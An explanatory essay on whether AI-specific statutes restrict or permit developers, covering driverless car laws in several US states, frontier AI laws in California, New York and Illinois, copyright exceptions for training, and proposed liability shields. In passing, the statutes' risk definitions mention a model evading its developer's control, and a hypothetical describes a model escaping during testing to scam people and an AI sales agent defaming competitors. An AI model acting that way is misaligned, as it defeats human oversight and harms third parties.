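# Do AI-specific statutes narrow or expand what developers may lawfully do?

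## General law, AI-specific statutes and the ways a statute changes what is lawful

An AI-specific statute is a law that applies because someone is using artificial intelligence, including software that drives a car. US states have passed such statutes for driverless cars since 2011, and legislatures have since turned to AI in health care and to the companies that train the most capable general models. Developers were already subject to general law, which applies whatever technology a person uses and includes negligence, product liability, consumer protection, professional licensing and traffic codes. Whether a new AI-specific statute gives developers more or less freedom therefore depends on what general law already allowed, forbade or left uncertain.

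### A car with no driver in Minnesota

It can be surprisingly hard to tell what general law already allows. In November 2025 Waymo, the robotaxi company backed by Google's parent Alphabet, began mapping Minneapolis streets with people behind the wheel, and it plans to carry passengers there later with nobody in the driver's seat. Asked whether Minnesota allows that, Frank Douma of the Humphrey School of Public Affairs said in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Driverless taxis in Minneapolis?* (2025) that "Minnesota law is silent, essentially, on the issue."

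A statute that doesn't mention driverless cars may leave it unclear whether they are lawful. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) define a driver as every person who "drives or is in actual physical control of" a motor vehicle. If a "person" has to be a human being, an empty car has no driver, and it is unclear whether rules written for drivers forbid the car or don't apply to it. But the Revisor's 2009 edition counts firms and corporations as persons, and on that reading Waymo could itself be the driver. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), written for a US Senate committee, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, likewise treats the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles as their drivers.

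Minnesota legislators considered two opposing bills in 2026. The one Waymo supported would have made driverless operation lawful on stated conditions and treated the driving system as a licensed operator (Burress, *Bill Summary H.F. 3513*, 2026). The other, backed by labor groups, would have banned autonomous vehicles until an advisory board could study them and develop a permit process (Mass Transit, *Bill to smooth arrival of Waymo, other self-driving vehicles*, 2026). Neither passed. The Minneapolis City Council then passed a local rule requiring a person in every autonomous vehicle, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and the council failed to override the veto on October 15, 2026 (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026). The existing code therefore stayed in place, and it remained unclear whether that code allows driverless operation.

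Doubt about what the law allows can itself discourage developers. Waymo said during the debate that it would rather help write state rules than risk "operating in an uncertain regulatory environment". Tammy Meehan Russell, whose company helps run an automated shuttle in northern Minnesota, said in MPR News' *As Waymo testing continues, Minnesota legislators weigh regulations for autonomous vehicles* that companies do not want to invest in testing if they see no path to deployment. So a statute can matter a good deal to a developer even if it only confirms what a careful lawyer would already have said.

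### Two meanings of "may lawfully do"

Calling Waymo's empty car lawful could mean that no rule prohibits it, so police and agencies have no grounds to stop it. It could also mean that Waymo will not have to pay if the car hurts someone. Conduct is often lawful in one sense but not the other. Smith concluded in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* that such vehicles were probably legal without a new statute, but added that behavior no law expressly forbids may still be negligent.

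Congress built the same split into the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Compliance with federal safety standards determines whether a manufacturer may sell a car, but, as Smith explains, a manufacturer that meets every standard can still be liable for an injury the car causes.

A prohibition can also apply when there is nobody to enforce it against. The trucking magazine Land Line reported that police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a driverless Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn, but could not write a ticket because there was no human driver to receive it.

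### Five things a statute can do

A statute can impose a duty or a ban, make conduct unlawful until an agency permits it, remove an existing ban, shield a developer from liability, or displace other law. All five can apply to Waymo's car.

Most driverless car laws start by imposing duties. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) requires an automated vehicle to have a recording device and liability cover, and to be able to bring itself to a stable stop if the driving system fails. It also addresses the San Bruno problem by having the ticket go to the vehicle's owner or the company that holds the state authorization. The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) requires a manufacturer seeking approval to certify that the car stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision. The data must be kept for three years.

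Requirements like these add cost but leave the business intact. The proposed Minneapolis ordinance would have gone further. Its sponsors wanted to require a "human monitor" behind the wheel, earning at least the minimum wage. In MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson called the proposal "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles". That is a fair description for a driverless taxi service, but the rule would have changed very little for the test drives Waymo was running at the time, which already had staff behind the wheel.

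A permit requirement reverses the usual presumption that conduct is lawful, because it prohibits the conduct until an agency approves it. Except for testing with a driver in the seat, California bars anyone from operating an autonomous vehicle on public roads until the Department of Motor Vehicles has approved the manufacturer's application. Texas now has a similar rule for anyone carrying goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. Violating the Texas rule is a misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense.

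How much a permit requirement restricts companies depends on what the agency may ask for. The Texas department must approve an application once the company has supplied the required statements and certified that emergency services have a plan for dealing with its vehicles, and the authorization never expires. The California department must be satisfied that the vehicles are safe, and it may add requirements for driverless cars or insist on a driver. Its approval of a driverless car takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the application.

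An agency can also restrict a permit. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Texas makes that harder. Before suspending an authorization on safety grounds, the department must give the company notice and time to fix the problem. If the company asks for a hearing and the state does not hold it within 60 days of the final decision, the authorization is restored automatically.

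Other clauses remove an existing prohibition. Legislators wrote traffic codes for human drivers, and some of the rules would unintentionally prohibit automated cars. New York, in Smith's 2013 example, required drivers to keep one hand on the steering wheel. The Texas act provides that, "notwithstanding any other law", an automated vehicle needs no licensed human driver while its driving system is engaged. Texas also exempted automated vehicles from the rule that cars giving app-based rides must have four doors, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis S.B. 2807* (2025). If general law contained no such prohibition, a clause of this kind only removes doubt about what is lawful.

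A legislature can also authorize a regulator to lift legal prohibitions. In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator waives or relaxes existing rules for an approved trial. The Texas act similarly lets the state's Public Safety Commission exempt automated vehicles from a specific traffic law if it finds no risk to public safety, though the exemption need not be tied to a trial.

Liability shields concern the other meaning of "lawful", whether a developer is liable for harm. Under the Florida Senate's *Exemption from liability for manufacturer when third party converts vehicle* (2024), the original manufacturer is not liable for defects caused when a third party converts its ordinary car into an autonomous one. The manufacturer can have the case against it dismissed, unless the defect was there when the car left its factory. The clause doesn't authorize anyone to drive, and an injured person can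 still sue the company that did the conversion. A safe harbor is a shield that developers get only by meeting conditions the legislature sets. Florida's clause would be one if it protected only manufacturers that followed a named safety standard, for example.

Finally, a statute can displace other law. In preemption, a higher government's law displaces a lower one's, and it may rule out stricter local standards, weaker ones or both. A legislature can preempt expressly, or judges can infer preemption, for instance where obeying both laws is impossible. Texas cities may not regulate automated vehicles at all. The Minnesota bill that Waymo supported would have imposed the same ban there, ruling out the ordinance that the Minneapolis council fought over.

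A federal statute that preempts state law may also limit lawsuits, because people injured by a product usually sue under state law. It may restrict what a jury can decide about a company's conduct even if Congress did not intend to shield companies from liability. A savings clause guards against this by keeping other law, such as the right to sue, in force. The 1966 vehicle safety act contains one for injury claims, but the Supreme Court has still found some of those claims preempted.

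### Narrower or wider than what?

Texas put nearly all of this into one act, which imposes duties, requires authorization, waives the need for a licensed driver and bars cities from setting their own rules. The act also gives trucking companies something close to a shield. If a company requires its contract drivers to use safety technology, that requirement may not be used as evidence that the drivers are its employees.

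Whether the act narrows or widens what developers may do depends on the provision and the baseline. The table compares five provisions first with Minnesota law, supposing the same text passed there, and then with Texas law before 2025.

| Provision of the 2025 Texas act | Against a silent code, as in Minnesota | Against earlier Texas law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No licensed human driver needed | Wider, since it ends the doubt | No change |
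| Vehicle must carry a recording device | Narrower | No change |
| Commercial driverless service needs state authorization | Wider if the old code forbade the service, narrower if it did not | Narrower |
| Cities may not regulate | Wider | No change |
| A state commission may waive traffic laws | Wider | Wider |

For a company already running driverless taxis in Austin, the act was mostly a new restriction, but the same text in Minnesota might allow that company to start operating there.

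Whether a statute narrows or expands what is lawful depends as much on the kind of conduct as on the baseline. The Texas authorization rule covers only commercial transport, so a private owner whose car drives itself home needs no authorization. California restricts deployment more than testing. A manufacturer may test with its own people in the driver's seat once it has $5 million of insurance or an equivalent, but it must wait for approval before driverless deployment, meaning public service by vehicles with no human driver aboard.

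California's legislature found in its 2012 act that the state "presently does not prohibit or specifically regulate the operation of autonomous vehicles". In *Autonomous Driving Bill Introduced in California (Plus Other State Developments)*, Smith (2012) described the bill, as first introduced, as treating autonomous driving as already legal, and noted that it left open who the driver was. The final text defines the operator as whoever sits in the driver's seat or, if nobody does, whoever causes the technology to engage. It also provides that the act shall not "limit or expand the existing authority" to operate these vehicles until 120 days after the department adopts its rules. This clause temporarily preserved existing law without settling what that law allowed. The legislature's finding is useful evidence of what was lawful before the act, but a court might have read the old code differently.

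People who write about these laws hold roughly three views. Some think AI-specific statutes mainly restrict developers, because general law already allowed most of what developers wanted to do. Others think the statutes mainly permit and protect developers' work, by removing earlier prohibitions and legal uncertainty and by limiting lawsuits and local rules. A third group thinks the effect depends on how each statute is drafted, and that the label "AI-specific" is of very little use for predicting it.

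## The view that AI statutes mainly restrict developers

People who think AI-specific statutes mainly restrict developers start from the general legal principle that whatever the law does not prohibit is permitted. They reason that a company needs no statute to make a new product lawful, so a statute about the product will mostly add conditions. Smith developed this argument in detail for automated vehicles in a 2012 study, which he updated for a law review in 2014.

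### Looking for a prohibition

Many people at the time assumed that driverless cars were illegal. Wikipedia described them as illegal on most public roads, and a *New York Times* op-ed called them illegal in all 50 states. Smith suspected that these writers had not checked. "An invention is not illegal simply because it is new," he wrote, so he searched an international treaty, the federal vehicle rules and the vehicle codes of all 50 states for a law that forbade automated driving.

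The treaty is the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which the United States ratified in 1950 (Smith, Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2012). Article 8 requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The treaty has the force of a federal statute, so no state can override it.

Smith read "control" broadly. He thought the people testing research cars had enough control because they could start them, stop them and intervene at any point. A car with nobody behind the wheel would probably comply too, if it drove at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human driver would. Such a car would in effect be under control whether its legal driver was a human, a computer or a company. This second reading is much less secure, because it makes an empty car's legality depend on someone's judgment of how well the car drives.

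The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets federal safety standards, and manufacturers must certify that new vehicles meet them. Smith found that these rules did not generally prohibit automated vehicles or place special burdens on them, with the possible exception of a rule about emergency flashers.

State codes were harder to reconcile with automated driving because their drafters assumed a licensed human driver who could exercise judgment, and some rules may in practice require one. New York, for example, required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and the District of Columbia required them to give "full time and attention" to driving. Rules on following distance might prevent automated trucks from traveling in a tight convoy. Smith concluded that state codes probably do not prohibit automated driving but may complicate it.

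Much of this depends on who counts as the driver. In Stanford CIS's *Driverless tech*, Smith said that under existing codes a human user could almost always count as the driver, wherever that person was, though he thought this was probably the wrong result for highly automated vehicles. But this reading does solve a problem with his premise. States already forbid people to drive without a license, so driving is not lawful by default. If the human user is the driver, a licensed user satisfies the code and the car is lawful, but if nobody is the driver, the car's legality is as doubtful as it is in Minnesota.

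### Regulated rather than legalized

Smith concluded that the first state statutes on automated vehicles, passed in Nevada, Florida and California, mainly regulated a technology that was probably legal already. Journalists had widely reported that these laws legalized it. Nevada required special registration for both the vehicle and its operator. A similar bill had failed in neighboring Arizona, and a developer there needed neither registration. On paper, Arizona therefore gave developers more freedom than Nevada, which had passed its statute to welcome them.

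Smith has kept to this position. In an essay on Robohub, a robotics website, he called it misleading to speak of the "legalization" of automated vehicles. In Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*, he described legality as "the default assumption" and said that "once you have specific legal frameworks implemented, then the rules become more onerous." He doubted such frameworks were necessary and thought they were probably aimed at the wrong things.

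Florida's *An act relating to vehicles with autonomous technology* (2012) is a good test of this claim because it includes the legislature's view of the earlier law. The legislature found that Florida did not forbid anyone to test or run self-driving cars on public roads and had no rules written specifically for them. California's legislature made nearly the same finding that year. The Florida act then required a human operator to be in the vehicle during road tests, able to monitor it and intervene, and required the company to show the state $5 million of insurance or an equivalent before testing began. Any autonomous vehicle registered in Florida also needed an accessible way to turn the technology on and off, an indicator inside the vehicle to show when it was on, and an alert telling the operator to take over if the technology failed.

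Measured against the legislators' own finding, these rules were all new restrictions. A company that wanted to test an empty car on a Florida road faced no state prohibition before July 2012, if the finding was right, and faced one afterward. (Florida dropped the insurance and human-presence conditions in 2016, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, though the operator still had to be able to stop the car remotely.)

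The same act also had clauses that favored developers. It provided that anyone with a valid driver's license may operate an autonomous vehicle in autonomous mode, and it introduced the shield for manufacturers whose cars someone else converts. On Smith's reading, the first clause confirmed a freedom people already had. The second was a real but narrow gain that did not help the company building the driving system.

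The people who prepared the bill did not all share Smith's premise. In the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2012), legislative staff repeated the finding that Florida did not prohibit the technology, but wrote on the same page that Nevada was the only place in the world where it was legal to operate autonomous vehicles on public roads. Both statements can be true only if "legal" means "authorized by a statute", the assumption Smith set out to refute. The House passed the bill 112 to 0, so its members evidently saw no need to settle the point.

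### From cars to AI models

The argument is stronger for general AI models than for cars. Vehicle codes often refer to drivers, and a hostile official can read those references as requiring a human. Companies that train language models face no equivalent code, and US law has not required them to get a license before training or releasing a model. General law still applies to what a model does, for instance through negligence or consumer protection claims, but it leaves developers free to build and release the model. A statute that regulates building or release therefore has very few existing restrictions to remove.

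California and New York have both passed such statutes. California's SB 53, available in an online archive of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027 and uses most of California's definitions.

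Both laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in making a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

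| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large developers | Large developers |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | Large developers, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Large developers, every three months or on a schedule the regulator agrees to |
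| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report an incident that puts life in imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Refrain from retaliating against staff who report dangers | All frontier developers | Not in the amended act |
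| File an ownership statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No such duty | Large developers, before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Some of these duties restrict developers less than they appear to in the table. Consumer protection law already forbids many misleading claims. The reports on new models cover matters such as release date, languages and intended uses, and a developer can include this information in the model card it publishes anyway. In both states, the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that released a model without the report would break the law, but the state could not fine it under those provisions.

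The most interesting example for the restrictive view is the framework duty in California's SB 53. Legislators acknowledged in the act that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. Now a large developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Before the act, a company that found a safety commitment inconvenient could usually abandon it. Now the company has to amend the framework and publish the amended version and its reasons within 30 days. The act lists the subjects a framework must address but lets the company choose its own risk thresholds and safeguards, so its lawyers have a reason to promise less.

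New York's law was originally much more restrictive. According to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required annual independent audits and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In March 2026, legislators removed the prohibition and the audit requirement and cut the penalties by 90%. Neither state now forbids a company to train or release any particular model on safety grounds.

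New York instead added a requirement to file an ownership statement. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing one and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This is a registration rule rather than a permit requirement, because the regulator doesn't have to approve the filing or judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. A year of daily penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

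People who worry about restriction can point to possible future enforcement and requirements. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that Attorney General Letitia James was setting up a unit to enforce the act. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The act lets the regulator write rules to implement its provisions and consider further reporting and publication requirements. Requiring a kill switch would probably take another statute, because it is not a reporting or publication requirement.

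The two acts also give developers little in return. Both leave every other legal duty in place. California bars its cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and both states exempt incident reports from public records laws. For a developer that faced no local rules, these benefits are small compared with the new duties.

### Objections to singling out AI

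Some holders of this view go further and argue that legislatures shouldn't write AI-specific duties at all. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Lyons (2025) describes an employer who rejects a job applicant because of his race. The applicant suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. Discrimination law already covers all three, so in Lyons's view a separate rule for the algorithm penalizes the tool without better protecting the applicant.

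Lyons's main examples are a Colorado act and a New York City rule. The Colorado act, as it stood when Lyons wrote, gave organizations that used AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and health care a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. An organization that took all the required steps got only a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so a plaintiff could still try to prove otherwise. New York City bars employers from using AI tools in hiring decisions unless they carry out a yearly bias audit.

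Lyons expects such laws to deter organizations from using AI even where it would make decisions fairer, since an algorithm's biases are easier to test for and correct than a human's. Lyons also expects them to favor big companies, which can afford audits and lawyers, but doesn't measure either effect. The first would fall mostly on organizations that use AI and reach developers indirectly, through lost customers. The second doesn't fit SB 53 well, because California's legislators placed the expensive duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller ones.

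Lyons's preferred alternative is Utah's AI law, which requires businesses to disclose that they are using generative AI with consumers and provides that using AI is no defense to a consumer protection claim. That statute is specific to AI and adds a duty. Lyons objects to imposing heavier liability for AI than for a person doing the same thing, and a legislature can pass an AI-specific statute without doing that.

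The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that general law already does much of what people want AI statutes to do. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, responded to generative AI by reminding its members that existing rules apply. Courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs with citations that an AI invented, under professional standards that long predate the technology. Cato also cites Rohit Chopra, who said in 2023, as head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

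In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a moratorium on state laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI. States could still have enforced general laws on fraud, discrimination or privacy against AI companies, and Cato thought this would leave the public reasonably well protected. In March 2026, according to Cooley, the White House was also urging Congress to override state AI laws. People who want less regulation would have little reason to work so hard to block AI-specific statutes if those statutes mostly permitted and protected AI. This suggests that the statutes mainly restrict developers, but the evidence mostly concerns those that states were passing in 2025 and 2026, not AI statutes in general.

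Cato defends general law but accepts that developers sometimes need a legislature or regulator to lift an old rule. It says general law can be too strict for a new technology, either because those who wrote it didn't have the technology in mind or because an agency interprets it too aggressively. Its example is federal transport rules, which the Department of Transportation has considered amending to make room for autonomous vehicles. Cato suggests regulatory sandboxes as one way around such obstacles.

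### How much "probably" concedes

The obvious weakness in Smith's study is the phrase "probably legal" in its title. A company deciding whether to put thousands of cars on the road might reasonably want more certainty, and Smith agreed that "definitely legal" sounds very different. He accepted that the early state laws reduced legal uncertainty, but only to a limited extent, and credited them with endorsing the technology's potential and setting basic safety requirements.

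Smith has also said that the answer may depend on who is reading the law. In Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, he said, "It comes down to a question of interpretation or enforcement discretion." A state that supports automated driving may well conclude that its laws already allow it, and a state that resists it will probably conclude the opposite. This seriously weakens the claim that statutes merely regulate what was already lawful. If a police chief or attorney general in a hostile state can treat the old code as a ban, a company there has little freedom for a statute to take away, at least until a court rules in its favor.

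The first of two good replies is that AI-specific statutes leave much of the doubt in place. Smith listed questions that remained open even in Nevada, Florida and California, such as how rules demanding "reasonable" or "prudent" driving apply to decisions that engineers made months earlier, and how courts would divide responsibility for a crash among manufacturers, owners and passengers. New definitions can also raise new questions. Florida's act treats whoever "causes" the technology to engage as the vehicle's operator, even if that person is not in the vehicle. Discussing similar wording in 2012, Smith asked what counts as causing the technology to engage and whether the person has to be human.

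The other reply is that a state can remove doubt without creating a regulatory framework. Smith advised states to audit their existing law for provisions that matter to automated vehicles before deciding whether any need changing. He drafted language for states that wanted to clarify their law. He also suggested that a legislature could declare its intent to promote safe technology on the roads, to guide judges in interpreting flexible words such as "driving". On this account, developers can get legal certainty without accepting registration, insurance and equipment rules.

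The second reply works, but it weakens the restrictive view somewhat. A clause declaring automated driving lawful is itself an AI-specific statute, and in a state with a hostile attorney general it would expand what developers can do. Smith's claim therefore holds better for the statutes he examined, with their registration rules and test conditions, than for every statute a legislature might write. The doubt also matters much less for AI models. Smith's difficulty was that vehicle codes are full of words like "driver" that officials can read either way, and general law has no similar word that an official could use to stop a company from training a model.

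## The view that AI statutes mainly permit and protect developers

Some people think most AI statutes give developers more freedom or protection than they had before, as a clause declaring driverless cars lawful does. Among those who hold this view, companies and some policy writers welcome the change because they think general law is too unpredictable, and lawsuits too expensive, for a technology that most businesses will come to depend on. Consumer advocates, AI safety groups and some law professors fear it because they think lawsuits and strict rules give developers a reason to be careful, and that a statute can remove this reason in return for a few published documents.

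### Permission to copy

Companies train language models by copying huge amounts of text, much of it under copyright. In the United States, whether that copying is lawful depends on fair use, a general doctrine that judges apply case by case. They weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The European Union and Japan have written exceptions into their copyright law instead.

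The EU's 2019 copyright directive deals with "text and data mining", meaning automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Article 3 lets research organizations and cultural institutions copy works to mine them for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone copy works to mine them for any purpose, including commercial ones, if the works are lawfully accessible and their owners have not expressly reserved the right. Website owners can reserve it with a machine-readable notice. The EU's AI Act later required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations, so its drafters evidently expected Article 4 to apply to model training.

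Japan's exception is broader. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed people to use a work in any way necessary for a purpose such as data analysis, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. Copyright owners cannot opt out, but the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm their interests.

American developers had to wait for judges to decide whether they could train on copyrighted work, and in three 2025 cases the rulings came only after the companies had done the copying. One federal trial judge rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters's case summaries. Another held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. A third ruled for Meta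 because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases.

A statute gives developers earlier notice of what they may do, but it doesn't answer every question. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the European exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized and could reproduce. Article 4 would not have covered Anthropic's pirated books either, because it applies only to lawfully accessible works.

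Whether such an exception widens what developers may do also depends on the law it replaces. EU copyright law has no general fair use doctrine, so without Article 4 a company that copied protected text for training would usually infringe. If Congress replaced fair use with the same article, some American developers would lose freedom, because a developer whose copying is fair use doesn't have to respect an owner's opt-out.

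Neither exception is strictly an AI-specific statute, since both cover many kinds of automated analysis. They are good evidence that a legislature can remove legal doubt in advance, but weaker evidence of what legislatures do when they write laws about AI. Some AI-specific schemes do grant permission directly, such as the sandbox pilots that let an AI prescribe medicine where licensing law would otherwise forbid it.

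### Ball's case for limiting lawsuits

A developer that is allowed to build a model can still be sued over what the model does. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, that the law should limit those claims too. He expects AI to become a foundational technology, like railroads, telecommunications, electricity and the internet. He says that for each of these, the United States set federal standards and eliminated or severely limited providers' tort liability (liability to people who sue over an injury) for what customers did with the service. A power company still has to pay if its badly maintained equipment damages someone's property.

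Ball's main example is an AI sales agent. A start-up builds the agent on a large developer's model and sells it to a struggling company, whose managers tell the agent to be more aggressive. The agent then defames competitors in a few of its many thousands of conversations. Defamation is unlawful, but it is unclear whether the managers, the start-up or the model developer should pay. Ball expects an injured competitor to pursue whoever has the most money, which is probably the model developer.

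In court, the developer would have to admit that it cannot fully predict its model's outputs or explain how the model works. The competitor's lawyer could also cite the developer's published safety framework as proof that it knew about the risks. Ball's argument is stronger now because California has since required large developers to publish such frameworks. A statute that restricts developers can therefore make a liability shield more attractive to them.

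Ball also objects that judges and juries would make national AI policy in private lawsuits, without any elected official's approval. Ball thinks juries would give more weight to the injured person in front of them than to benefits spread thinly across the economy.

The historical comparison supports only part of this. Railroads, telephone companies and electric utilities were heavily regulated for most of the period in which the law limited their liability, and regulators often controlled their prices and required them to serve the public. The internet is a better precedent for protection with little regulation. Ball accepts that a liability shield alone would probably be unwise, and would offer it to companies that choose to be certified by private bodies overseen by government. Companies that did not take part would face ordinary lawsuits.

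Ball would also limit the shield to misuse by customers. If a model escaped during a company's internal testing and began to scam people, Ball would hold the company liable.

### Illinois SB 3444, clause by clause

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have gone further than Ball in some respects. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing.

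The shield applies to "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a human did it.

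Under these thresholds, victims' families could sue a developer for negligence if its model helped someone kill 99 people with a chemical weapon, but the developer could be immune if the weapon killed 100. The immunity protects developers most where a mistake does the most damage, though one could defend it because the largest claims are the most likely to bankrupt a developer. It also covers harm that a released model causes autonomously, which is hard to describe as misuse by a customer.

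A developer would qualify if it had published two documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the bill mainly removes liability for negligence (failing to take reasonable care) and for defective products, where liability doesn't require fault.

One of the two documents is a safety protocol that summarizes, at a high level, matters such as testing, risk thresholds, cybersecurity and monitoring. The other is a report, published when the model is released, that summarizes the results of the developer's risk assessments. The developer may redact both to protect trade secrets. It also writes the protocol itself, so a vague one would be easier to satisfy. To qualify for the shield, the developer must have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol must describe how the developer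 will monitor a model it deploys, but the text does not make the shield depend on the developer doing that monitoring.

Several clauses make these conditions easier to meet:

- The publication conditions fall away if the developer does not reasonably foresee that a new model will differ materially, in capability or risk, from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.
- A developer with a similar protocol is deemed to comply if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or makes an agreement that lets a federal agency examine its models.
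- A developer is also deemed to comply if it follows another state's substantially similar framework.

The last of these matters most, because large developers already have to publish safety frameworks and model reports under California's SB 53. They could argue that they qualified for the Illinois shield without doing anything new. The second clause is also loosely drafted. It deems the developer to have complied with the whole subsection, including the exclusion for intentional and reckless harm. A reckless developer could therefore argue that the shield still applies, though a court would probably reject that argument.

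The bill does not require anyone to publish anything. A developer that ignored it would remain under general law, and the only violation the bill creates is a false or misleading certification about a federal agreement. Compared with general law, the bill therefore almost entirely expands what developers may do without being liable for the consequences. That expansion might have been temporary, because the act, including the shield, would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

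OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on policy at OpenAI, argued that inconsistent state rules would create friction without doing much for safety (PPC Land, 2026). The year before, OpenAI had asked California's governor to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

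Anthropic opposed SB 3444, and so did several lawyers who work on AI liability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued that developers need the threat of liability to make them worry about catastrophic risks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, so that insurers would have to work out how large the risks are. Nuclear law follows that approach, making operators liable regardless of intent and backing them with an industry insurance pool, which paid roughly $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident. SB 3444 did not require insurance or create a fund for victims.

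Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which favors stronger rules, said 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The bill's exemption was narrower than that question implies, so the figure probably overstates opposition to the actual text. But Cunningham also thought it "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief".

By May, OpenAI had backed away from the safe harbor. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes Niedermeyer's testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" and that OpenAI had been silent on that provision. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a rival bill, SB 315. An earlier version of SB 315 would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune (2026).

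Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, which would mainly have protected developers, but passed SB 315, which mainly restricts them. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws, Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, and it adds the annual independent audits that New York's legislators had dropped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists a committee deadline of April 24 as that bill's last action.

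### The RISE Act and California's SB 813

In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a narrower shield, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. It would override state claims, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

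In return, the developer would have to publish more than under SB 3444. It would need a model card describing training data, testing and limitations, and a specification that includes the hidden instructions the model receives. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update these documents after discovering a serious new way the product can fail, and would lose its immunity for any later harm caused by its delay. The immunity would still not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

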